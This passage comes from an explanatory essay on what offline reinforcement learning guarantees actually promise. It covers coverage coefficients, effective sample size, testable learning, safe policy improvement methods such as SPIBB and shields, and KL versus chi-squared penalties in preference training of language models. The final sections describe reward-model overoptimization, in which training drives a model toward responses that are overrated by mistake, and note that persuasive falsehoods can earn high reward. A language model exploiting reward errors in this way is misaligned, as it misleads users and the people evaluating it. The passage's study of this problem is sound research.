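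More data can also make a wrong model look better. In the earlier example, with records at 100 mg and 300 mg, the drug might work for half of the patients at both doses but for only 30 per cent at 200 mg. A straight line would predict 50 per cent at 200 mg, and with a million patients at each recorded dose, the 95 per cent interval for that prediction would be plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. The line fits both recorded doses perfectly, so the records can't show that it is wrong. Records at 200 mg would expose the mistake, but a hospital that had them could estimate the drug's effect at that dose directly, without the line.

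### What the records show about coverage

The clinic with three treatments can calculate its coverage coefficients from patient counts, but for a sequence of decisions the coefficients also depend on how patients' conditions would change under the new policy. Suppose 1 per cent of the records come from patients with kidney failure. If that share would be 2 per cent under the new policy, the ratio for those records is 2, and if it would be 50 per cent, the ratio is 50. The hospital cannot tell which is right without knowing how often the policy would lead to kidney failure, which is part of what it was trying to learn.

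For linear models, anyone can compute a bound on a refined coefficient that holds for every policy at once. Jiang and Xie note that, if the features are limited in size, this bound is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features in the data. That eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in their least-represented direction. The bound is extremely conservative. If the model is a table with 10,000 pairs of situation and action, the bound is at least 10,000, even for a policy that stays within the best-recorded part of the table.

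Another useful number comes from importance sampling, which weights each recorded history by how much more likely it would be under the new policy. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted histories would carry as much information as the weighted ones. It equals the number of histories when all the weights are equal and is far smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

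Suppose a hospital has 10,000 histories of nine decisions each. The doctors chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always picks one particular action in each situation. A history matches the new policy at all nine steps with probability 1/512, so about 20 histories match. Each gets a weight of 512 and the others get zero. With exactly 20 matches, the effective sample size is

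(20 × 512)² / (20 × 512²) = 20.

The estimate is then the average outcome of 20 patients. For a success rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.30, compared with 0.014 for 10,000 patients. A report that mentions only the 10,000 histories would badly mislead readers. Researchers have published treatment policies with similarly small effective samples.

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size further. If 19 of the 20 histories had a weight of 1 and the last had a weight of 100, the effective sample size would be 1.4, and that one patient would account for 84 per cent of the estimate.

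A large effective sample size is weaker evidence of good coverage than a small one is of poor coverage, though. For example, half of the new policy's patients might follow a course of treatment that appears in only one history per 100,000. Those histories would have a weight of 50,000, and all others a weight of 0.5. A log of 10,000 histories has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the rare ones. Every weight in it is then 0.5, and the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum possible, even though the log has no data on the treatment that half of the patients would receive.

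A second check catches this case, because the weights should average about 1 and they average 0.5. But neither check detects wrong weights. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the probabilities used in the weights are wrong and the comparison is unfair. The weights can still average 1 and the effective sample size can be large.

Steier recommends using coverage estimates to decide whether to deploy a policy. If coverage falls below a threshold, the hospital doesn't use the new policy and instead reports an interval for its value until it has more data. Steier suggests two measures of coverage, a ratio and a leverage score. The ratio compares how often the policy would meet a situation and action with how often the data contain them. Estimating it means assuming that the true ratio is in a chosen class, which is another realizability assumption.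 The leverage score measures how unusual a case's features are compared with those in the data. It depends on having the right features, because a patient with ordinary age, blood pressure and lactate may be unusual in some way that the features leave out. With either measure, somebody also has to choose the threshold.

These gates are still worth having because they can stop a hospital from using a policy with obviously poor coverage, which is a common enough problem. But passing a gate doesn't establish that the theorem's coverage assumption is true.

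### Testing the model on held-out records

In ordinary prediction, a programmer sets aside some labelled examples and counts the model's mistakes on them. The count estimates the error rate, however badly the programmer chose the model. Offline learning has no equally simple test, because the records contain the true value of only the policy that produced them.

Steier proposes a diagnostic that fits linear value functions to data from a random policy and then measures their Bellman errors on records not used for fitting. If the errors grow with the length of the problem, the linear model is probably wrong. Hospitals don't treat patients at random, so few could run this test as described.

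Even with suitable data, the squared error can favour the wrong candidate, as it did in the earlier example of patients who recover or get worse on Tuesday. Using held-out records doesn't fix this. The correction needs Bellman completeness, one of the assumptions the test was meant to check.

With a simulator, the programmer could run the same situation and action twice and multiply the two gaps between prediction and target. The randomness in the two runs is independent, so it cancels on average, and the product ranks the candidates correctly without any assumption about the class. A hospital can't rerun a patient's situation this way. Even if it could, a small error on the recorded cases would still have to carry over to the cases that arise under the new policy, so the guarantee would still depend on the coverage coefficient. Steier acknowledges that people can rarely check Bellman completeness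 in practice.

One condition is easier to check. With a linear class, a program can solve for the value function directly instead of repeating fits. Jiang and Xie show that this needs only realizability, as long as a certain matrix, which the program can estimate from the log, is safely invertible. In the two-situation example the matrix is a single number,

½ × [1 × (1 − 1.9) + 2 × (2 − 1.9)] = −0.35.

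The number isn't zero, so the equation has one solution, w = 0, which is correct, even though repeated fitting diverges on the same data. If γ were 5/6, the number would be zero and every w would solve the equation. So a user can check this number to see whether the equation has a single solution. But there is no natural threshold for being "safely" away from zero, because doubling the features quadruples the number without changing the problem, and Jiang and Xie say it is hard to interpret when the data come from a different policy. The realizability assumption remains untested.

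The lack of a simple test also makes it hard to choose settings, such as the size of a neural network or the strength of a penalty. Jiang and Xie point out that even if a programmer knows that one of two candidate value functions is exactly right, the standard methods can't identify it without a further class of helper functions. The programmer could use fitted value estimation to compare the resulting policies, but that method has its own settings to choose. Foster and colleagues' theorem, which uses a class of two functions, shows that better methods can't fully remove this difficulty.

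Xie and Jiang found a way to choose between candidates by assuming more about the data. Their method, called BVFT, rounds both candidates' values and groups together all situations and actions on which the rounded pairs agree. If values run from 0 to 1 and the rounding has ten levels, there are at most 100 groups, however many situations there are. The method then tests each candidate for consistency within this much smaller problem, and uses a tournament if there are more than two. For this to work, the data must cover the policy in the artificial grouped problem. Jiang and Xie call this a complicated assumption. It would be difficult to explain to a hospital, and even more difficult for the hospital to check.

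### Algorithms that certify their result or abstain

A more promising approach is to build the check into the guarantee. *Testing Distributional Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan, 2022) introduced this idea, known as testable learning, for prediction problems where fast methods exist only if the data follow a convenient distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian.

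Their main example is the halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted measurements and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. An ordinary guarantee would be that if the measurements are Gaussian, the learned rule makes at most ε more errors than the best halfspace. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan add a test, and require two things of the pair:

- If the test accepts, the learned rule is within ε of the best halfspace with high probability, whatever the distribution is.
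- If the measurements really are Gaussian, the test accepts with high probability.

The first requirement means that the user no longer has to believe the Gaussian assumption, because whenever the test accepts, the guarantee about the learned rule holds even if the assumption is false. The second requirement rules out a test that always abstains.

This is possible because the test checks only whether certain simple averages, such as means, variances and averages of products, are close to their Gaussian values, and the proof needs nothing else about the distribution. The test doesn't have to establish that the data are Gaussian, which no finite sample can do under the usual measures of distance. The guarantee is still relative to the best halfspace, so if every halfspace is bad, the certified rule may be bad too.

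With n measurements per case, the method's running time is about n raised to the power 1/ε⁴, leaving out smaller factors. For ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 10,000, so nobody could run the method at that accuracy. Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues later found much faster versions that guarantee only an error within some constant multiple of the best halfspace's. For some other classes, testing takes far longer than learning. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that for convex sets the running time grows exponentially with n if the method has to test its assumption, but roughly exponentially with √n if it may trust it.

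*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, by Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan (2023), extends the idea to cases where future data differ from the training data. The learner gets labelled examples from the training population and unlabelled ones from the new population. If its test accepts, the learned rule has a low error rate on the new population. The test must accept if the two populations have the same distribution of measurements.

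Suppose a hospital has learned to predict which patients will respond to a drug, and wants to use the rule at a second hospital. Many halfspaces may fit the first hospital's records perfectly and agree about most possible patients, but disagree about some. Without knowing any outcomes, the second hospital can count how many of its patients the rules disagree about. If they disagree about 200 out of 10,000, and one of the rules is right at both hospitals, every rule that fits the records is wrong about at most 2 per cent of the second hospital's patients. If they disagree about 4,000, the learner should abstain. Finding the region of disagreement is hard in general, but the paper gives an efficient method for halfspaces when the first hospital's measurements are Gaussian. It also gives results for decision trees and combinations of halfspaces.

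The guarantee still assumes that a single rule works at both hospitals. If the second hospital's patients have a new strain of the disease and respond differently despite identical measurements, the test can accept even though the rule fails. When no rule is perfect at both hospitals, the error bound includes the smallest combined error that any one rule has on the two populations. Nobody can estimate this error without outcomes from the second hospital.

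Neither paper covers sequences of decisions, and extending them would be difficult because the test for shift needs a sample of the cases the system will face. A hospital has such a sample for the first decision, because it can look at who is being admitted. For later decisions, the cases depend on what the new policy has already done to the patients, so no sample exists until somebody uses the policy.

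The example with drugs U and V shows that some sets of assumptions can't support this kind of guarantee with a realistic amount of data. In every version of that example, the class contains the best policy's value function and the data cover the comparator. A correct test of those two assumptions would therefore pass every time, even though the learned policy would fall well short of the comparator in at least one version. A workable test would have to check a stronger condition. Steier lists a method for validating Bellman completeness with residual tests among the field's open problems.

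Steier also describes policy certificates, the closest equivalent in sequential problems to an accept-or-abstain rule. A certificate is an upper limit, updated for every new case, on how far the current policy falls short of the best one. The user deploys the policy once the limit is low enough. If it stays high, the user needs more data from new trials.

A small trial is also the most direct way to check an offline result. If a hospital uses the learned policy on 400 randomly chosen patients, it can estimate the policy's success rate to within 0.07 at 95 per cent confidence. The estimate requires independent outcomes and future patients who resemble the 400, but no assumptions about value functions or coverage. However, the trial exposes 400 patients, rather than all of them, to the risk that offline learning was supposed to avoid.

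## What does safe mean when the standard is the old policy?

A guarantee can also compare a new policy with whatever people were doing before. Researchers call this safe policy improvement, and they call the existing policy the baseline. The promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(new policy) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ,

where ζ is the largest loss that counts as acceptable. This is the usual inequality with the baseline as the comparator and ζ as the error.

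"Safe" here means "probably not much worse than before". At the clinic with three treatments, the baseline is the old habit of giving almost everyone treatment A, which works for about 60 per cent of patients. If ζ is 0.05, a new policy that works for 55 per cent counts as a safe improvement, even though it is worse. The clinic could keep the promise perfectly by changing nothing, so the difficulty is keeping it while changing the policy.

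The baseline is a convenient comparator because it usually generated the logged data, in which case its coverage coefficient is 1. The guarantee matters most where mistakes take a long time to show. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where results can take years and a bad update could stay in use until they arrive.

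### Testing a policy before switching to it

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement, which uses importance sampling to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's return and accepts the policy only if that bound is at least as high as the baseline's return. Like other uses of importance sampling, it works poorly over long sequences.

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tries several ways to calculate the bound. A concentration inequality, such as Hoeffding's, is valid but loose. A t-test gives a tighter bound, but it treats the average as normally distributed, so the paper describes policies that pass it as only "semi-safe". Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020) that this assumption is false when there are few histories.

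The concentration bound can be very loose. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) compares it with a newer method as the amount of data grows. The newer method's relative lower bound rose from −0.13 to 0.85, while the concentration bound stayed within 0.01 of zero. The concentration bound can require ten million histories to become tight.

### Copying the old policy where records are scarce

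Laroche and colleagues instead limit where the new policy may differ from the old one. Their method, SPIBB (short for the title of their paper), works as follows:

1. Count how often each pair of situation and action appears in the log.
2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold. For these pairs, the new policy copies the baseline's probability exactly.
3. Use the counts to estimate what each action earns and which situation follows it.
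4. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

The paper illustrates step 4 with four actions, and also shows a variant that has no proof of safety.

| Action | Estimated value | Old probability | Enough records? | SPIBB | Variant without proof |
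|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but it has too few records, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 1 looks worst and also has too few records, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.1. The variant can lower the probability of a poorly recorded action but can't raise it above the baseline's, so it drops action 1.

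With a threshold of 20, the clinic would keep giving C to about four patients in every 10,404 and would give everyone else B. The true success rate would rise from about 0.60 to 0.68. With a threshold of 1,000, it would keep the old probabilities for B and C and give everyone else A, so its policy would not change.

### The threshold that the proof needs

Laroche and colleagues also give a formula for how many records of a pair are enough:

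N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ),

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and V the largest possible return. Take 25 situations, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first factor is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 320,000, and the logarithm is 25.6. The threshold is therefore about 8.2 million records for each pair.

Most of the logarithm comes from 2^S, because the proof has to control the estimated probability of every possible set of next situations at once. Bringing all 100 pairs up to the threshold would take at least 820 million records. SPIBB doesn't require that, since it copies the baseline for any pair that falls short. But if a hospital had eight million records in total, no pair could reach the threshold, and SPIBB would return the old policy unchanged.

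The formula comes from an earlier result that SPIBB extends. SPIBB's own theorem gives twice the error for the same number of records, so reaching an error of 0.1 takes four times as many records.

| Threshold (records per pair) | Error in SPIBB's theorem |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 328,000 | 1 |
| 33 million | 0.1 |

In the theorem, the allowed loss is this error minus the new policy's estimated gain. If returns lie between 0 and 1, that gain is at most 1, so at a threshold of 20 the allowed loss is still at least 127, even though no policy could lose more than 1.

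Laroche and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 20 in their experiments. At those settings the theorem is true but guarantees nothing, so the argument for SPIBB depends on its experimental results.

### How it performed

The main test was a simulated five-by-five grid in which a program tries to get from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible policy's was 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets of each size and averaged the results over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

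Ordinary offline learning, which relies on its estimated model everywhere, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. More data didn't reliably fix this, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, with slight exceptions when the threshold was low and the log contained only ten histories.

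High-confidence policy improvement was also nearly safe on the grid. But the researchers tried several values of δ and reported the best, 0.9. That is a nominal confidence level of 10 per cent, so this result doesn't rest on a strong guarantee either.

The variant without a proof was safer than SPIBB and earned more reward in most tests. This seems to be because a sensible baseline avoids bad actions, so the actions rarely recorded in its data tend to be worse than average, and dropping them usually helps. When the researchers collected the data by choosing actions at random instead, SPIBB did slightly better.

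The quality of the baseline mattered too. In randomly generated problems with 50 situations, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in their worst runs when the baseline was already very good. When the baseline was barely better than random, ordinary learning earned more and was among the safest methods, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets.

Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version of SPIBB for a simulated helicopter, where exact situations almost never repeat. This version replaces counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contains. On average, ordinary deep learning performed worse than the baseline and SPIBB performed better. With thresholds of 8 or more, SPIBB also improved the worst tenth of runs. These results are again experimental evidence, because the theorem covers only problems with a finite list of situations.

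The researchers could find the bad runs because they could try every learned policy in a simulator, whereas a hospital would have to try its policy on patients.

### Making the records go further

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reports that practitioners often set the threshold by hand instead of calculating it. The researchers used 200, and also tried 1,000 in one problem. Their main idea is to pool records that depend on the same unknown probability. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so data from any square helps estimate it for all of them. Pooling reduced the data needed more than 100-fold in two of their five test problems.

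They also discard any action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome. Such an action can't be the best, so they can reject it without data. In two problems, this also reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100.

Pooling lets one wrong estimate affect many situations at once. Some runs ended up worse than the old policy, and the losses were more severe with pooling than without. All these losses were within the allowed ζ, but ζ was very large. One problem was a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores one point and a loss minus one, so total scores run from −20 to 20. With a threshold of 200, ζ was 41.36, which would have allowed even a fall from winning every round to losing every round. With a threshold of 1,000, ζ was 19.09, which still allows a fall from breaking even to losing almost every round.

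A guarantee of useful size is possible if the new policy stays very close to the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a budget. Each change in an action's probability uses up some of the budget, and changes to rarely recorded actions use up more. One theorem limits the loss to the budget times V/(1 − γ), provided that the change is at least as good as the baseline in every situation under the estimated model.

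In the 25-situation problem, limiting the loss to 0.1 means a budget of 0.005. If two actions have 10,000 records each, the policy can move about 6 per cent of cases from one to the other. With 20 records each, it can move 0.3 per cent. Such changes are modest, but they come with a guarantee that needs thousands of records per situation-action pair instead of millions. Larger changes require an extra assumption about the true transition probabilities, which nobody knows.

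All these methods need the baseline's probabilities, and doctors don't write theirs down. Simão and colleagues estimate them from how often each action appears in each situation, and prove that the guarantee still holds, but with a larger error and lower confidence. In the 25-situation problem with rewards of at most 1, keeping the added error to 0.1 would take about 25 million histories, even if we let the chance that the guarantee fails double from 5 to 10 per cent. In their experiments, estimating the baseline reduced performance only slightly. But for a situation that never appears in the log, their estimate gives every action the same probability, even those no doctor would consider.

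An estimated hospital baseline is also an average over doctors. If two doctors each treat half of the patients, with success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, the baseline is 60 per cent. A policy that matches this baseline does not improve on the better doctor.

### When the old policy does harm

Suppose the old policy seriously harms 2 per cent of patients, or 200 in every 10,000. Under the definition of safe policy improvement, a new policy that harms the same 200 people and changes nothing else counts as safe, even with ζ = 0. More data makes the comparison more precise but doesn't make the standard stricter.

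The new policy may even harm more people than the old one, because the guarantee is only about the reward. It doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a harm that the reward includes. The following example has three possible rewards.

| | Patients who recover | Patients seriously harmed | Reward: recoveries only | Reward: minus 1 per harm | Reward: minus 2 per harm |
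|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New policy | 65% | 6% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The new policy triples the number of people harmed, yet it is an improvement under two of the three rewards. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on how many recoveries someone decided would offset one serious injury. In the vasopressin study, an injury that affected none of the five measures in the reward would not count.

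Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of SPIBB, that it relies on a baseline people assume to be safe and puts no limit on how dangerous the resulting policy is.

### Limiting the harm itself

One remedy is to leave harm out of the reward and limit it separately. Researchers call algorithms that bound undesirable behaviour in this way Seldonian. Satija and colleagues published a Seldonian version of SPIBB in 2021, which Galesloot and colleagues describe as adding constraints on expected costs. If the cost is 1 for each seriously harmed patient and 0 for everyone else, the expected cost is the harm rate. A limit of 2 per cent then rules out the new policy in the table, however many more patients recover.

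A limit like this still needs evidence. If a hospital tried a policy on 300 patients and harmed none of them, it could be 95 per cent confident that the harm rate is below 1 per cent, assuming independent outcomes. If some patients are harmed, the hospital needs many more. Measuring a rate of about 2 per cent to within one percentage point takes roughly 15,000 patients with Hoeffding's inequality. These figures are for patients treated under the new policy; with old records, the effective sample size may be far smaller than the number of patients in the log. Limits also cover only the harms that someone thought to specify.

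Galesloot and colleagues instead use a shield, which is a rule that forbids actions with too high a risk of disaster. They treat performance and safety as two guarantees with separate assumptions. Somebody has to specify the unsafe situations, the goal situations, and which situations can follow which. The program uses the log to estimate a range for each transition probability, then calculates each action's risk of reaching an unsafe situation before the goal, using the worst probabilities in those ranges. The shield forbids any action whose risk is above a chosen limit. SPIBB then runs on the remaining actions, using a baseline from which the forbidden actions have also been removed.

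The safety theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, every allowed action leaves a way to continue that keeps the risk within the limit. The policy might not continue that way, because the shield doesn't count risks already taken.

Suppose a doctor can treat a patient now, which always works, or wait an hour, which has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Waiting once and then treating has a total risk of 10 per cent, so a shield that limits total risk to 20 per cent allows it. If no disaster occurs, the patient is in the same condition an hour later, and the shield allows waiting again. A policy that waits ten times has a 65 per cent chance of disaster, even though the shield allows each wait.

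The limit was 20 per cent in three of the four test problems and 1 per cent in the fourth. The theorem also assumes that every situation has at least one action within the limit. This may fail when there is little data, because the ranges are wide. One test problem is a frozen lake with 64 squares, four moves and up to three outcomes per move. With 20 records of a move, the range for each outcome's probability is about plus or minus 0.49, and narrowing it to plus or minus 0.05 takes about 1,900 records. If no action is within the limit, the program allows the closest one and any others nearly as good, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

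Still, over 1,000 repetitions of each test, the shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones when data were scarce, and about equally well when data were plentiful. In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 situations, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On the frozen lake with small datasets, the shielded program avoided the holes but never reached the goal, so its policy was safe but not useful.

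The shield also changes the performance guarantee, which now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield forbids a good but slightly risky action, the shielded baseline may be worse than the original, and so may a new policy that matches it. In some tests, the shielded baseline got worse as the log grew, because narrower ranges allowed more actions to fall under the fixed limit.

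### Safe records with the wrong reward

Sometimes a program learns safe behaviour from the log even though its reward contains no information about safety. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on standard test datasets. For many of these policies, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true values multiplied by −1. In one task, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, policies trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better and stayed upright longer than the policy that produced the data.

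This happens because the recordings stop when the robot falls, and a pessimistic method assigns the worst-case value to whatever the data don't cover. Suppose every recorded reward is zero, and the method values anything beyond the data at −1 per step. With γ = 0.95, falling immediately is worth −20, falling after ten steps is worth about −12, and never falling is worth 0. The program therefore learns to stay upright, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct.

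They also prove a version of the result. If the log contains only safe situations, some safe policy can stay within them, and the method is pessimistic enough, then the learned policy rarely leaves the safe situations, whatever the rewards are. For the learned policy to also perform well, the data must cover the best policy, and the policies that stay within the data must be nearly as good as the best policy.

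This offers a simple way to use a log that contains some accidents. In another set of tests, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a recorded safety cost and ran ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. These did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, which used all the data. Safety costs were generally low, except in tasks where a robot moves in a circle. But this approach requires someone to have labelled the accidents correctly.

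The effect disappears when the data don't favour good behaviour. In halfcheetah, a task with a running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Datasets from a mixture of good and bad policies also gave poor results, because there were many ways to stay within the data and only some were good. So broad data coverage makes a wrong reward more dangerous, although it makes it easier to compete with the best policy when the reward is right.

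An intensive-care record ends when a patient dies, but also when a patient recovers and leaves the unit. A program that avoids the end of the data would therefore favour long stays, unless the programmer marks recoveries as good endings. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour if the data are biased against what the user wants.

Many offline methods penalise a policy for moving away from the data. Developers use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to a reference model. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that penalising distance from the data doesn't make a policy safe, because ordinary datasets may contain unsafe situations. Their method uses a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set. They acknowledge that this can be hard to ensure, and that a policy trained to imitate only safe records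 may still sometimes take actions that those records don't contain.

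## What is promised when a language model is kept close to a reference model?

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually penalise it for moving away from an earlier version, the reference model. The standard penalty guarantees little, because a trained model can count as close to the reference model and still give, one time in ten, a response that the reference model almost never gives. A stricter penalty supports a guarantee that the trained model does nearly as well as any alternative whose responses the reference model often gives. But both penalties measure distance from the reference model, which may do things that the people it learned from never would.

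### Training on human preferences

A language model is a policy in which the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The model gives each possible response a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reference model is typically one that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. It writes two responses to each prompt, and people pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores any response. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

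Most of the theory assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each response a has a true reward r(a), and people prefer a to b with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

People choose one response over another 73 per cent of the time if its true reward is one point higher, and 95 per cent of the time if it is three points higher. The true reward only summarises what people choose, so a persuasive falsehood that they like has a high true reward.

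The reward model learns from comparisons of responses that the reference model wrote. A response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts almost never appears in those comparisons, so its score is a guess based on other responses. Training then favors the responses with the highest scores, including those that are high by mistake, just as a clinic that trusts its best estimate tends to pick a rare treatment whose few results were good by chance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's scores kept rising while the true reward fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

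To limit it, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the natural logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. Its unit is the nat. Training maximises

average score − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, aims at the same balance without fitting a separate reward model.

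### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response with probability 0.000001. The trained model gives it with probability 0.1 and scales down all the others evenly. The KL divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a coverage coefficient C that averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. (The coefficient K in earlier sections was the largest ratio.) For the same change,

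C = 0.1 × (0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × (0.9 / 0.999999) ≈ 10,000.

C matters because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, the average error on the trained model's responses is at most √C × ε. Suppose the reward model is right about every response except the rare one, which it overrates by a full point. Then ε is only 0.001. The trained model gives the overrated response one time in ten, so the average error on its responses is 0.1, which equals the bound of √10,000 × 0.001. This hundredfold increase can't be inferred from the KL divergence of 1.06.

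Training can easily end up there. Suppose every other response is worth 0.5 and the reward model scores it correctly, while the rare one is worth 0 but scores 1. The table shows how often the trained model gives the worthless response if training finds the exact optimum. The last column uses β × C in place of the KL penalty. This is the chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues recommend, apart from constants that make no difference.

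| β | With the KL penalty | With the chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.025 | 99.8% | 0.0011% |

Under the KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its score divided by the penalty weight β, so halving β can make an occasional failure nearly certain. Under the chi-squared penalty, the probability grows only in proportion to the score divided by β.

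A tight enough KL limit does guarantee that the model loses little true reward. Mroueh uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true reward can't differ from the reference model's by more than √(KL/2). A divergence of 1.06 nats therefore allows a loss of up to 0.73. To rule out a loss of more than 0.05, developers would have to keep the divergence below 0.005 nats, which leaves very little room for improvement over the reference model.

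An example from Huang and colleagues also explains why DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, as developers had noticed. The reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two other responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, have a probability of 0.0005 each. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 comparisons contains neither of these two, so the data can't show which is better. If the fitted rewards swap their values, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless response 96 per cent of the time and the decent one 4 per cent, and every response that people judged becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

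### What the chi-squared penalty guarantees

The chi-squared penalty works because it grows faster than the error it controls. The reward model can overrate the trained model by up to √C × ε, and the penalty subtracts β × C. Whatever C is, the difference is at most ε²/(4β), which is 0.0025 when ε and β are both 0.01. The penalty is thus a form of pessimism, because it lowers a policy's score by at least as much as the reward model might overrate it, apart from that small remainder. The KL divergence is at most ln C, which is much smaller than √C when C is large.

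The comparator also pays the penalty, so the guarantee depends on the comparator's own coefficient. With C now standing for that, and leaving out constant factors,

J(comparator) − J(trained model) ≤ √C × ε + β × C + ε²/β.

With the best β for a given comparator, the right-hand side is about √C × ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the comparator is the reference model, C is 1 and the trained model can be worse by up to about 0.01. If the comparator always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in 100, C is 100 and the possible loss is about 0.1. For a one-in-a-million response, C is a million and the formula gives 10, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole range of rewards. Developers therefore get a promise only about the best responses that the reference model gives fairly often, not about excellent ones that it almost never gives.

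Huang and colleagues build this penalty into χPO, a method that changes one line of DPO and that they describe as "provably robust to overoptimization". The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the data are independent comparisons between responses generated by the reference model. It also assumes realizability, which here means that the class of language models under consideration contains the one that would be best under the true reward minus the penalty. The true rewards must lie in a known range, and the rewards implied by the candidate models must stay within a limit, which developers can enforce by clipping.

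The full bound depends heavily on the range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to R, it contains a factor of at least R × exp(2R), which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model itself. Suppose the coefficient is 10, the logarithm of the number of candidate models is 30, and there are a million comparisons. With R = 1, the bound is about 0.13 before constants, but people then prefer the best response to the worst only 73 per cent of the time. If people agree 99 per cent of the time about some pair, R must be at least 4.6. At R = 4.6, the bound is about 780 before constants, although rewards can differ by at most 4.6.

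The best value of β depends on the comparator's coefficient C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from the data. A single default value works for all comparators, but the error then grows with C instead of √C.

The experiment tested the method on summarising online posts, using a language model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's summaries were better than baseline summaries. The figures for how often they were better are averages over three runs.

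| β | Passes through the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. The new penalty helps when developers train for too long or set β too low, as the theory predicts DPO will have problems in those cases. But χPO also got worse with four passes at β = 0.05, so "robust" can't mean that more training never hurts. The experiment used one task and a small model, with a language model as the judge.

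### When people's preferences don't fit a single score

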